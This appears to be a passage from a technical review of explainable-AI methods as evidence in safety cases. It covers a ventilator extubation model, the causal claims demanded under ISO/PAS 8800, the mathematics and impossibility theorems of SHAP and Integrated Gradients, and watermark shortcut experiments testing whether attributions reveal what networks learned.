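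Jia and colleagues also suggest that counterfactuals could help doctors see what would make a patient ready, while leaving the plan to the doctors' judgement. This use needs care with a network that learned from doctors' decisions, because switching the ventilator to partial support may change the prediction without making the patient's lungs stronger.

### The safety argument, claim by claim

Jia and colleagues present the argument in GSN. The top claim is that the model meets the requirement for timely extubation, and the strategy is to argue for this across each phase of development: data, choice of algorithm, training, and verification and validation. The argument for the last phase requires claims about technical validity, performance and clinical validation, and the clinical validation claim depends on robustness and clinical association. A diamond marks each claim that needs further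 support.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The data are conformant, complete, accurate, balanced and relevant | None (undeveloped) |
| The choice of algorithm considers performance and explainability | The network's higher area under the ROC curve |
| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influence functions, for excluding failed extubations; the rest is undeveloped |
| The software is technically valid | None (undeveloped) |
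| The model performs well | The same areas under the ROC curve |
| The model is robust | Reasons for choosing DiCE, and counterfactuals for one patient; needs more cases |
| The clinical association is valid | Reasons for choosing DeepLIFT, and the ranking, which the team checked against the literature and with clinicians |

The diagram makes the gaps easy to find, which is a strength. Jia and colleagues left the parts on data and technical validity undeveloped because their study did not cover them in detail.

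Jia's thesis gives more detail about the data. All values use the same units, the team corrected or discarded outliers, the features come from earlier studies, and 40% of the patients are women. The team also filled gaps where it could and discarded patients whose records were still incomplete, so the dataset is complete in the sense that the network has a value for every feature. But discarding incomplete or erroneous records removed 63% of the adults who survived to leave hospital, and the thesis does not show that the patients who remained resemble those removed.

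The most serious gap, which no diamond marks, is that none of the evidence measures whether predictions are timely. The area under the ROC curve treats each hourly record as a separate case, so it does not show how early or late the network first predicts that a patient is ready. If a patient spends 100 hours on the ventilator and the network switches to "ready" ten hours too soon, it is still right for 90 of those hours. The explanations cannot fill this gap, because a network can use sensible features and give stable predictions when those features change slightly, yet still be ten hours early.

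Jia and colleagues do not claim that their evidence justifies using the network. They consider explanations valuable but insufficient, and expect that clinical trials will often be necessary as well. They also point out that explanations describe what a model does but do not show whether it is right to do so, and clinicians still have to judge that.

A stronger argument would start with a measurable version of the requirement. For example, the team could set a limit on how often the network predicts readiness more than a few hours before a successful extubation, and a stricter limit on how often it does so before a failed one. Clinicians would have to choose the limits and decide which early predictions were mistakes and which showed that the doctors had waited too long. The hourly records already contain the times needed for the first count, and the 249 excluded patients would provide the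 data for the second.

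## Which kind of explanation can support which claim

Even a perfectly faithful feature ranking could not have shown whether the ventilator network's predictions were timely. The argument therefore fails at premise 2, that this kind of explanation could reveal a violation. Engineers can check this premise before computing any explanations, because it depends only on the content of the claim and the method's type of output.

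A mismatch between an explanation and a claim is easy to miss when the claim is about causes. Under standards for self-driving cars, developers should explain how a condition such as fog leads to dangerous behaviour, but the most popular explanation methods list important features instead.

### Pearl's three levels

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, divides questions about cause and effect into three levels:

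- Association, P(*y* | *x*), concerns what seeing *x* tells us about *y*. For example, customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss.
- Intervention, P(*y* | do(*x*)), concerns what happens to *y* when somebody sets *x*. A shop might ask what would happen to sales if it doubled a price.
- Counterfactuals, P(*y*ₓ | *x*′, *y*′), concern what would have happened in a case that has already turned out differently, such as whether a headache would have gone without the aspirin.

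Answering a question requires information from the question's own level or a higher one. Suppose a car's records show that it misses more stop signs when its camera lens is dirty. The dirt may be hiding the signs, or rain may be both dirtying the lens and making the signs hard to see. The records could look the same in either case, but cleaning the lens would help only in the first. Finding out which is true requires cleaning some lenses and checking whether the car then misses fewer signs.

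Experiments have a similar limit. Suppose that in a drug trial, half the patients who take the drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or half the patients may recover only with it and the other half only without it. The trial cannot distinguish these cases, so it cannot show whether a patient who took the drug and did not recover would have recovered without it.

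A structural causal model is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost all such models, observational data do not settle questions about interventions or counterfactuals.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800, proposes a causal model of how AI components go wrong. A triggering condition, such as fog, activates a fault or weakness in the component and causes an error, which can spread through the system and lead to hazardous behaviour. Priyadershi and colleagues explain that the specification requires a safety analysis to identify these errors, faults and weaknesses. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine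 learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists a similar requirement for datasets, which is to identify potential insufficiencies, their root causes and their potential to violate a safety requirement.

The requirements Hawkins lists do not prescribe a method for finding the causes. An annex of the specification gives an example of STPA, in which analysts work out by hand how a control system could act unsafely and what could cause it to. For verification, Hawkins uses tests and formal verification, for instance to measure how much haze a road-sign detector tolerates before its mean average precision falls below 0.90. A 2024 ISO draft includes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter to the output, but only in an informative annex.

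These demands may change. ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026, and in October it registered a project for a new set of general requirements, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026).

### Nineteen criteria and six methods

Priyadershi and colleagues at NVIDIA turned such demands into a scoring rubric with 19 criteria drawn from AMLAS, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262, the main standard on the functional safety of vehicle electronics. The criteria cover seven stages: hazard identification (four criteria), safety requirements (two), data management (three), model development (one), verification (two), monitoring in use (three) and incident investigation (four).

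For each criterion, the team judged whether a method's type of output could satisfy it fully, partly or not at all, regardless of how well engineers implement the method.

| Method | Output | Satisfies | Partly | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | Graph with arrows from causes to effects | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | Path from a cause to an outcome | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactuals | Changed inputs that give a different output | 5 | 7 | 7 |
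| SHAP | Ranked list of features | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Chain-of-causation trace | The model's own written reasons for its action | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| GradCAM | Heat map of an image | 2 | 3 | 14 |

The four criteria for hazard identification are a directed chain from cause to effect, the size of the effect, control for common causes (such as the rain in the lens example), and a list of triggering conditions. SHAP fails the first because it ranks factors without showing which ones affect which. It might rank fog first and sign visibility second, but it could not show that fog acts by making signs less visible.

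Each criterion is worth two points if a method satisfies it and one if it does so partly. The team treats structural causal models and causal tracing as causal methods, and calculates for each stage

gap = (best causal score − best other score) / maximum score.

At the hazard identification stage, the structural causal model satisfies all four criteria and scores 8 out of 8. Counterfactuals, the best non-causal method, score 3, which leaves a gap of (8 − 3) / 8 = 62.5%. Priyadershi and colleagues conclude that a stage needs a causal method if the gap is at least 30%. Incident investigation and data management also exceed this threshold, with gaps of 50% each. At the other four stages, causal methods have no advantage.

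SHAP was the most common method in a survey of 84 papers on explainable self-driving. Priyadershi and colleagues found no structural causal models at any stage in that survey or in a second one.

### The pilot on driving clips

The team tried three of the six methods on a vision-language-action model, which takes camera video and produces both a planned path for the car and short written reasons. They disturbed 1,996 real driving clips with brightness, darkness, random noise, fog, rain, motion blur or a blocked sensor. Each clip appears once clean and 39 times disturbed, for a total of 79,840 rows.

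In silent failures, the end of the planned path moved by more than a metre but the written reasons stayed the same. The active disturbance was among SHAP's top five features in 52.9% of matched cases, so a reviewer who read only those five would have missed it in nearly half of them. In one case, the car was approaching a stop signal and added brightness moved the path by 32 metres, but SHAP ranked brightness eighth. These misses may not be entirely due to SHAP, because it was applied to a separate model that the team had fitted to predict how far the path would move, and that model accounted for only about 12% of the variation.

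The structural causal model had a perfect record in the rubric, but in practice it missed real effects. The team used algorithms that infer a causal graph from statistical tests on the data. At the strict threshold of 0.01, the algorithms accept a link only if one that strong would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The resulting graph connected only brightness, darkness and noise to changes in the path. Fog appeared at 0.05, but rain, motion blur and the blocked sensor were still missing at 0.10. A simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips showed that all seven disturbances affected the path, so an engineer who took the missing link as evidence that rain is harmless would have been wrong. Priyadershi and colleagues attribute the missing links to smaller effects and sparse data, which made the test too weak to detect them.

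When the team tried to infer which disturbance was active from its downstream effects on the model's behaviour, they were right 30.4% of the time, slightly less often than if they had always named the most common disturbance (30.8%). A method can therefore produce the right type of output for incident investigation and still give an investigator no useful information.

Priyadershi and colleagues themselves added the disturbances to the clips, so their comparison of clean and disturbed clips is an experiment and belongs to Pearl's second level, although they call it correlational. The pilot's most complete evidence about the seven disturbances therefore came from a plain intervention test, which is not among the six methods in the rubric.

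### Objections to the rubric

The researchers scored the methods themselves. They defend this by saying that they judged only types of output, which leaves less room for opinion than judging quality, and that changing any single score by one step leaves all three gaps above 30%. They also plan to have two or three outside raters score the methods blind, and promise to downgrade any verdict the raters contest. Until then, the margin is modest. Two one-step changes in favour of the best non-causal method would reduce the gap to 25% for incident investigation and 17% for data management. Only hazard identification would still pass the 30% threshold, at 37.5%.

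Several criteria also depend on how the team read the standards. When a clause calls for causes, they take this to mean causes in Pearl's sense, supported by interventions or counterfactuals, though they acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. Safety engineers often use "causes" to mean a reasoned account of what could go wrong, such as the 19 possible causes of a sudden dose change that the sepsis team found using guidewords. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a root-cause argument in which engineers start from observed failures, test competing hypotheses about them, and show that a fix removes the hazard. This argument needs experiments but not a causal graph fitted to data.

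The label "hazard identification" is doubtful too. ISO/PAS 8800 puts hazard analysis outside its scope and leaves it to standards for the whole vehicle. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) notes that the specification assumes developers have already done the safety analyses and written the system-level requirements. The clauses behind the cause-and-effect criterion cover analysis of the AI system itself, which comes later. Developers still have to provide the chain, but the rubric arguably places it at the wrong stage.

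The pilot itself supports the objection that a method of the right type can be wrong. Priyadershi and colleagues accept this and call the right type of output necessary but not sufficient. They sensibly add that a method of the wrong type can still help engineers decide what to investigate, provided nobody presents it as the main causal evidence.

### Causes of the output and causes in the world

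A claim about causes may concern the model or what it makes predictions about, such as patients or roads. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) separates the two by distinguishing a true feature, such as a patient's blood pressure, from the number entered into the algorithm. Changing that number can change the output without changing the patient. The inputs therefore cause the output, whatever the causal relations in the patient's body.

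One of their examples shows why this matters for SHAP. A model outputs the value of *x*₁, which is 0 or 1 equally often, and a second feature, *x*₂, always equals *x*₁. Among the cases where *x*₂ is observed to be 1, the average output is 1. If engineers set *x*₂ to 1 and let *x*₁ vary as usual, the average output stays at 1/2 because the model ignores *x*₂. SHAP has versions based on each of these averages. When both features are 1, the observational version gives *x*₂ a score of 1/4, and the interventional version gives it 0.

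Priyadershi and colleagues class SHAP as purely associational and conclude that it cannot answer questions about interventions. This is too broad for claims about a model's output, because interventional SHAP combines the model's responses to changes in its inputs. Correcting the classification would not change their conclusion about hazard identification, though. SHAP scored at most 3 out of 8 there, and full marks for measuring the size of an effect would add at most 2, leaving it at least 37.5% short of the maximum.

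For claims about the world, the label applies to both versions. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, a page of SHAP's documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues warn against assuming that SHAP shows what to change to get a better outcome. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a version that accounts for causal relations between the features, but somebody has to supply those relations from outside the model.

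The label also applies to the pilot. SHAP explained the separate model that predicted path changes, so even an interventional score would show only what influences that model's predictions. The driving model was part of what the separate model described. The same limit applies whenever engineers explain a surrogate, as Jia did for sepsis.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found in two experiments that the choice between interventional and observational SHAP depends on the claim. For a model that predicts whether borrowers will default, they replaced each applicant's features with average values, starting with those SHAP ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. In the second experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking found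 more of the 40 because it shares credit among correlated genes even if the model uses only one of them. This makes it useful for screening genes, though biologists would still have to test them.

Sharing credit can also help detect proxies. Chen and colleagues point out that the observational version can give a score to a deleted feature if the remaining features carry the same information. A non-zero score for gender may therefore justify looking for proxies, but it is not evidence that the model uses gender as an input, so an acceptance criterion that uses SHAP should specify the version. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends the same for research papers, and *Null importance* (2026) notes that the meaning of a zero score depends entirely on this choice.

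Counterfactual questions are much easier to answer about a model than about a patient. Pearl observes that nobody can rerun an experiment on treated patients to see how they would have fared without the drug. But an engineer can rerun a model on the same record with one value changed, and the result is exact if the model has no random component. A counterfactual from DiCE can therefore show that the ventilator network would have given a different output if a patient's record had been different, but it cannot show whether that patient would have breathed unaided.

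Claims about a model's internal workings need the same care. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses a language model that refuses harmful requests. If researchers can predict refusals from one layer's activity, they have found an association, but the layer may play no part in producing the refusals. If changing that activity changes how often the model refuses, the layer has an effect under the tested conditions. This does not show that the layer is the only mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of request.

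The following table matches common claims with suitable evidence, assuming that premises 3 to 5 also hold.

| Claim | Suitable evidence | Unsuitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses shock index | Interventional attributions or an intervention test | Observational attributions, which can credit a feature the model ignores |
| The model rarely or never uses gender | Intervention tests on many patients, or a proof | A low rank, or a missing arrow in a fitted graph |
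| Low blood pressure never counts against the drug | Intervention tests that record the direction of each change | Permutation importance, which has no sign |
| A different blood pressure would have changed this patient's recommendation | A counterfactual, confirmed by running the model | A global ranking |
| Fog hides signs from the detector, so the car brakes late | Experiments on each step, or a causal model that experiments have confirmed | A feature ranking or heat map |
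| Raising this patient's blood pressure would help | Clinical trials and medical knowledge of the patient | Any explanation of the model alone |

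## What feature attributions measure

Interventional SHAP scores can show that a model uses shock index, but not that it ignores gender, even if the score for gender is low. This is because of how SHAP calculates the scores, which a reviewer can work through by hand for models with one or two features.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Let *N* be the set of all *d* players, and let *v*(*S*) be the amount that a group *S* would win on its own, with *v*(∅) = 0 for the empty group. The players join in a random order, and each receives the amount by which the winnings rise when they join. The Shapley value of player *j* is the average of this amount over all orders:

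*φ*ⱼ = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every group *S* that does not contain *j*. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of *S* join before *j*. With two players, each joins first half the time, so

*φ*₁ = ½ [*v*({1}) − *v*(∅)] + ½ [*v*({1, 2}) − *v*({2})].

Shapley proved that only this division satisfies four axioms:

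- Efficiency: the shares add up to *v*(*N*).
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the team plays two games and pools the winnings, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the separate games.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* outlines the proof. In a game whose value is 1 if every member of some set *T* is present and 0 otherwise, the dummy axiom gives players outside *T* nothing, and symmetry and efficiency give each member 1/|*T*|. Every game is a weighted sum of games like this, so additivity fixes the shares in every game.

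SHAP treats the features as the players. The winnings are the model's output for one case minus its average output, so the scores add up to that difference. An exact calculation needs *v* for every group of features, and the 48 features in the sepsis data form about 280 trillion groups. Most software therefore estimates the scores from a sample of groups, although a faster exact method exists for decision trees.

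### What it means to remove a feature

To calculate *v*(*S*), the software needs the model's output when only the features in *S* are known. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the software has to fill in a value. It can use a fixed reference value. Interventional SHAP instead draws the missing values from the data at random, regardless of the known features, and averages the outputs. Observational SHAP draws them only from cases that match the known features. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that Shapley's proof gives a unique answer only for a given *v*, and that different choices of *v* can give very different scores.

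Suppose a hospital database stores every blood pressure twice. Feature *a* comes straight from the monitor, and *b* is a copy that a nurse enters in the chart an hour later. The two always agree in the stored records, but *b* arrives too late for a real prediction, so the safety team requires that the model not use *b*. Both features have mean 0, and both are 1 for the patient we consider here. The model is *f* = *a*.

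| Known features | *v*, interventional | *v*, observational |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| *a* | 1 | 1 |
| *b* | 0 | 1 |
| *a* and *b* | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when *b* alone is known. The interventional version then draws *a* from all patients, whose average is 0. The observational version draws it from patients with *b* = 1, all of whom also have *a* = 1. The interventional scores are

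*φ*ₐ = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = 1 and *φ*_b = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0,

while the observational scores are

*φ*ₐ = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.5 and *φ*_b = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.5.

The model passes with interventional scores of (1, 0) and fails with observational scores of (0.5, 0.5). It should pass, because it never reads *b*. The model *f* = *b* breaks the requirement, but its observational scores would also be (0.5, 0.5), because the two models give the same output on every stored record. The interventional scores differ between the two models because they are computed by running each model on records in which *a* and *b* disagree. The database contains no such records, but they will occur in use whenever the nurse has not yet updated the chart.

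Observational scores can help engineers look for proxies. Using health-survey data on 25,535 people, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years. The model did not use body mass index, but observational SHAP still assigned it credit.

However, observational scores are harder to calculate reliably. If no other patient has exactly the same blood pressure, age or weight, each of these values identifies the patient, and all the features get equal scores. Sundararajan and Najmi found that even a tiny amount of noise in the data could cause this. Software can avoid it by also counting patients with similar values as matches, but the scores then depend on how similar the values must be. In a linear model of diabetes that used only three of ten features, observational SHAP gave non-zero scores to the other seven.

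Duplicate features cause a further problem if the team retrains the model, because the new model may rely on *b* instead of *a*. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that in such cases no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining and rank one feature above the other in every pair. If one model relies more on *a* and another more on *b*, any fixed order is wrong for one of them. The paper recommends averaging the scores over many retrained models, which leaves *a* and *b* tied. The tie describes the training method fairly, but it would hide which copy the deployed model relies on, and the requirement about late chart entries depends on which one it is.

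### A useful feature with no information of its own

Some features, called suppressor variables, improve a model's predictions although they carry no information about the target by themselves. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is linked to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a model can predict the disease better if it corrects the reading for age.

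In a simple version, the target is *z*, the blood-pressure reading is *a* = *z* + *d*, and *b* = *d* is the part of the reading due to age. If *z* and *d* are independent, *b* alone gives no information about *z*. But the model *f* = *a* − *b* recovers *z* exactly, so it is the best possible model. Suppose *z* and *d* are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and a patient has *z* = 1 and *d* = 2, so *a* = 3 and *b* = 2. The model outputs 1, and interventional SHAP gives *a* a score of 3 and *b* a score of −2.

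Observational SHAP also gives *b* a non-zero score. When only *a* is known, the best guess for *z* is *a*/2 = 1.5, and when only *b* is known, it is 0. The scores are therefore

*φ*ₐ = ½ (1.5 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = 1.25 and *φ*_b = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1.5) = −0.25.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives similar results for LIME, permutation importance and counterfactuals. In this example, the nearest counterfactual with an output of 0 has *a* = *b* = 2.5, so it changes the age term as well as the reading. Looking only at the highest-ranked features does not solve the problem, because a suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the informative feature.

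Haufe and colleagues conclude that experts cannot decide whether a model is sound just by comparing such scores with medical knowledge. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease might reject the best possible model. Interpretable models have the same problem, since someone can read the weights 1 and −1 and still misunderstand what the second weight is for.

The score for *b* is correct as a statement about the model, because raising *b* by 1 lowers the output by 1. It misleads only if the reviewer takes it to mean that age predicts the disease. Wilming and colleagues favour methods that give suppressors a score of zero, such as one based on the covariance between each feature and the model's output. But the covariance method would give the late chart entry the same score as the monitor reading, although the model never reads the chart.

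| Measure for feature *b* | Duplicate, *f* = *a* | Suppressor, *f* = *a* − *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 0 | −2 |
| Observational SHAP | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Change in output when only the input *b* rises by 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Correlation with the output | 1 | 0 |

The suppressor also complicates rules against using a feature. The output of *a* − *b* is independent of age, although the model uses age as an input. If developers delete *b* to comply with such a rule, the best remaining model is *a*/2, whose output does depend on age and has a correlation of 0.71 with the age term. A requirement that "age must not matter" should therefore specify whether it prohibits using age as an input or prohibits outputs that vary with age, since no accurate model can satisfy both in this example.

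When an unexpected feature gets a high score, engineers can check whether it is associated with the target in the data. If it is, the model may be using a shortcut. If it isn't, the feature may be a suppressor, and they should check that the correction will still work in use. At a hospital whose equipment already adjusts blood pressure for age, *a* would equal *z*, and the same model would output *z* − *d*, which is wrong for almost every patient.

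### Integrated Gradients and its baseline

Integrated Gradients is a common attribution method for neural networks. The user chooses a baseline input *x*′, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input *x* and adds up how much each feature contributes to the change in output along the way:

IGⱼ = (*x*ⱼ − *x*′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ at the point *x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)] d*α*.

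The scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), where *x*′ is the baseline. They therefore explain a difference from the baseline, and a different baseline can change them completely. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* illustrates this with the model *f* = *ab* and the input *a* = *b* = 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets 0.5. With a baseline of (1, 0), *a* gets 0 and *b* gets 1, because only *b* changes along the line from the baseline to the input.

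As with DeepLIFT, a feature whose value equals its baseline value always gets an attribution of zero. A team could therefore make a forbidden feature look harmless for any patient by choosing a baseline with the same value, so the acceptance criterion should fix the baseline in advance.

The scores also depend on how the model behaves along the whole line from the baseline to the input, including at points that look nothing like real cases. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, tested this by placing a bump in a model's output and moving it in a circle. The bump was always far from the input they were explaining, yet the scores changed substantially when it crossed the line.

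### The impossibility theorem

Reviewers often use an attribution to infer what would happen if a feature changed. They take a positive score to mean that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero to mean that the feature makes no difference. Both readings can be wrong even for a model with one feature. Fever and hypothermia are both dangerous, so suppose a model estimates a patient's risk as *t*², where *t* is the patient's temperature in standard deviations from the average. If *t* is normally distributed, the average output is 1, and both versions of SHAP give temperature a score of *t*² − 1.

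| *t* | Output | SHAP score | Effect of a slightly higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | Raises the risk score |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Raises the risk score |
| −2 | 4 | 3 | Lowers the risk score |

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for attributions that are complete and linear. An attribution is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline data. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would give it. Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP have both properties. Observational SHAP is not linear in this sense when features are correlated. In the duplicate example, it gives *a* a score of 0.5 instead of 1.

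The theorem has two main conditions:

- The feature can vary within some range around the input *x*, and the baseline data include values outside that range.
- The developers' type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour in question near *x* with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

Suppose a reviewer wants to use the attribution for *x* to decide between two behaviours near *x*, such as "the output ignores this feature" and "the output rises with this feature". Let specificity be the probability that the reviewer correctly accepts the first behaviour, and sensitivity the probability that they correctly detect the second, each for the least favourable model. Then, however the reviewer interprets the scores,

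specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin already achieves a total of 1. The proof works because changing the model far from *x* changes the average output, and therefore the score, without affecting the model's behaviour near *x*. A model can therefore combine any behaviour near *x* with any score, so two models can behave in opposite ways near a patient and have identical scores.

*The Attribution Impossibility* mistakenly describes this theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Interventional SHAP has both properties, and the theorem limits what a reviewer can infer from that method's scores.

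The result affects one of the acceptance criteria suggested earlier, that low blood pressure should never count against a vasopressor in explanations for 500 patients. A model could meet this criterion and still recommend the drug less strongly if one of those patients' blood pressure fell further. The scores compare each patient with the average patient, but the requirement is about a change in the same patient.

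### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee fails for the least favourable model, but a particular model may be much easier to interpret. For linear models, *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that any attribution with three common properties reduces to each feature's slope multiplied by its value, so the scores reveal how the model behaves. However, scores can mislead even for simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues examined the one-feature models *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn at random, and found that under mild conditions the sign of the score gives the wrong direction for between a quarter and a half of them. SHAP and Integrated Gradients also performed close to random guessing in most of their experiments on trained networks.

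The theorem also assumes that the reviewer has the attribution for only one input. Scores for several inputs can reveal more. In the temperature example, the score is −0.75 at *t* = 0.5 and −0.64 at *t* = 0.6, so the output must rise between them. This inference is harder with many features, because the scores of other features can change too.

An interventional score clearly larger than the sampling error shows that the model uses the feature somewhere, because the dummy axiom gives a score of exactly zero to any feature the model never uses. A score of zero does not show that the model ignores the feature, as the patient with *t* = 1 illustrates. Computing the scores more accurately would not help, because *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) demonstrates that even exact Shapley values can be zero for features that are relevant to a prediction. In an assurance case,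 a clearly non-zero score for gender can therefore be a strong defeater of the claim that the model ignores gender, but a score of zero can only weakly support it.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise engineers to define the question precisely and then answer it by running the model. For example, engineers can test whether a watermark affects the diagnosis from an X-ray by randomly changing the watermark's pixels many times and checking whether the output changes. This works if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, since otherwise the random changes could miss a narrow spike. In one example, the output cannot change faster than the inputs, and the question is whether 5% changes to ten pixels can change the output by more than 1%. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time and never give a false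 alarm.

The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so this approach works best for narrow questions. Many feature requirements are narrow enough to check with the intervention tests described earlier, and the theorem is another reason to prefer those tests to attributions.

### Choosing the assumptions

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 survey, concludes that every attribution method relies on assumptions. It sorts these assumptions into five choices and proposes a checklist for reporting them.

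| Choice | Question it answers | Example of a method affected |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | SHAP |
| Reference | What is the input compared with? | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |
| Path | Which inputs lie between the reference and the actual input? | Integrated Gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which changed inputs count as nearby? | LIME |
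| Conservation rule | How does a network pass credit back from one layer to the layer before? | DeepLIFT |

Two methods can therefore disagree about the same prediction without either being wrong. The requirement often determines which one to use, as the rule against late chart entries did for the two versions of SHAP. Haufe and colleagues likewise recommend that researchers who design explanation methods first find out what users need to know, then define it formally, and only then develop a method that provides it.

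## Whether explanations show what the model has learned

Matching an attribution method to the requirement determines what its scores are meant to measure. Premise 3 also requires the scores to match the model, which nobody can verify by hand for a neural network with millions of parameters. Researchers instead test explanation methods on networks whose behaviour they have arranged in advance, usually by putting a shortcut into the training data and checking whether the explanations reveal it.

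### The watermark in the horse pictures

The standard example of explanations successfully showing what a model has learned dates from 2019. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a network that distinguished pictures of horses from pictures of cars, using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to draw heat maps of the pixels that contributed to each answer. The maps highlighted a photographer's copyright watermark that was linked to the horse class, so the network could use it to recognise horses.

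LRP starts with the network's output and passes it back one layer at a time. If neuron *j* has relevance *R*ⱼ and receives a contribution *z*ᵢⱼ from each neuron *i* in the layer before, neuron *i* gets

*R*ᵢⱼ = *R*ⱼ × *z*ᵢⱼ / (*z*₁ⱼ + *z*₂ⱼ + …).

A neuron with a relevance of 0.6 and contributions of 2 and 1 from two inputs therefore passes back 0.4 and 0.2. The total relevance stays the same in every layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output. Inspecting thousands of heat maps by hand is impractical, so the team also used a method called Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to group similar ones automatically.

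Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature salience* that the story combines two observations: the heat map highlighted the watermark, and the watermark was linked to the class. Neither observation shows what the heat map would have looked like for a network that did not use the watermark.

### A controlled test with cats and dogs

Clark and colleagues made the missing comparison using 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In a balanced version, half of each class had the watermark, and in a third version no picture had it. They trained 25 networks on each version and measured the area under the ROC curve on all three kinds of test data.

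| Watermark in training | Class-linked test | Balanced test | No watermark in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The fall from 0.92 to 0.79 confirms that the class-linked networks had learned the shortcut. The balanced networks did equally well everywhere, so they had not learned it.

The team then applied five attribution methods (Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP and two versions of LRP) to the same test pictures with and without the watermark. For each picture, they divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. The ratio was typically about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it for all three kinds of network. An edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, produced similar maps.

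The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio (measured by *R*²). Whether the training watermark was class-linked or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. When networks trained without a watermark were included, training explained 8% to 31%, but the watermark's importance was highest in those networks.

The 2% to 3% slightly understates what the scores contain, because the total variation includes the large difference between pictures with and without the watermark. Excluding that difference, the share is about 5% to 10%. That is still of little use to a reviewer, who has one network and sees the watermark highlighted in either case. Clark and colleagues also ignored the sign of the scores. A class-linked network should treat the watermark as evidence for "dog" fairly consistently, so signed scores might have separated the networks better.

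A high score for the watermark can also be accurate. The networks trained without watermarks did somewhat worse on pictures that had them, so the watermark did affect their outputs. A heat map that highlights the watermark may faithfully reflect this effect without showing whether the network has learned to link the watermark with dogs. Suppressors present the same difficulty, because a model uses them although they carry no information of their own.

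Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones, and trained new networks. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed about equally well. But the gradient-based SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it, and Integrated Gradients did so for two of the three kinds of network. The baseline is probably part of the reason. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients favours bright pixels under the original encoding and dark pixels under the reversed one.

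A second experiment, with 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, linked the class to the lightness of the whole picture. Networks trained on these data fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced pictures. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. The fifth, deconvolution, reacted to changes in lightness only in networks that had learned the shortcut.

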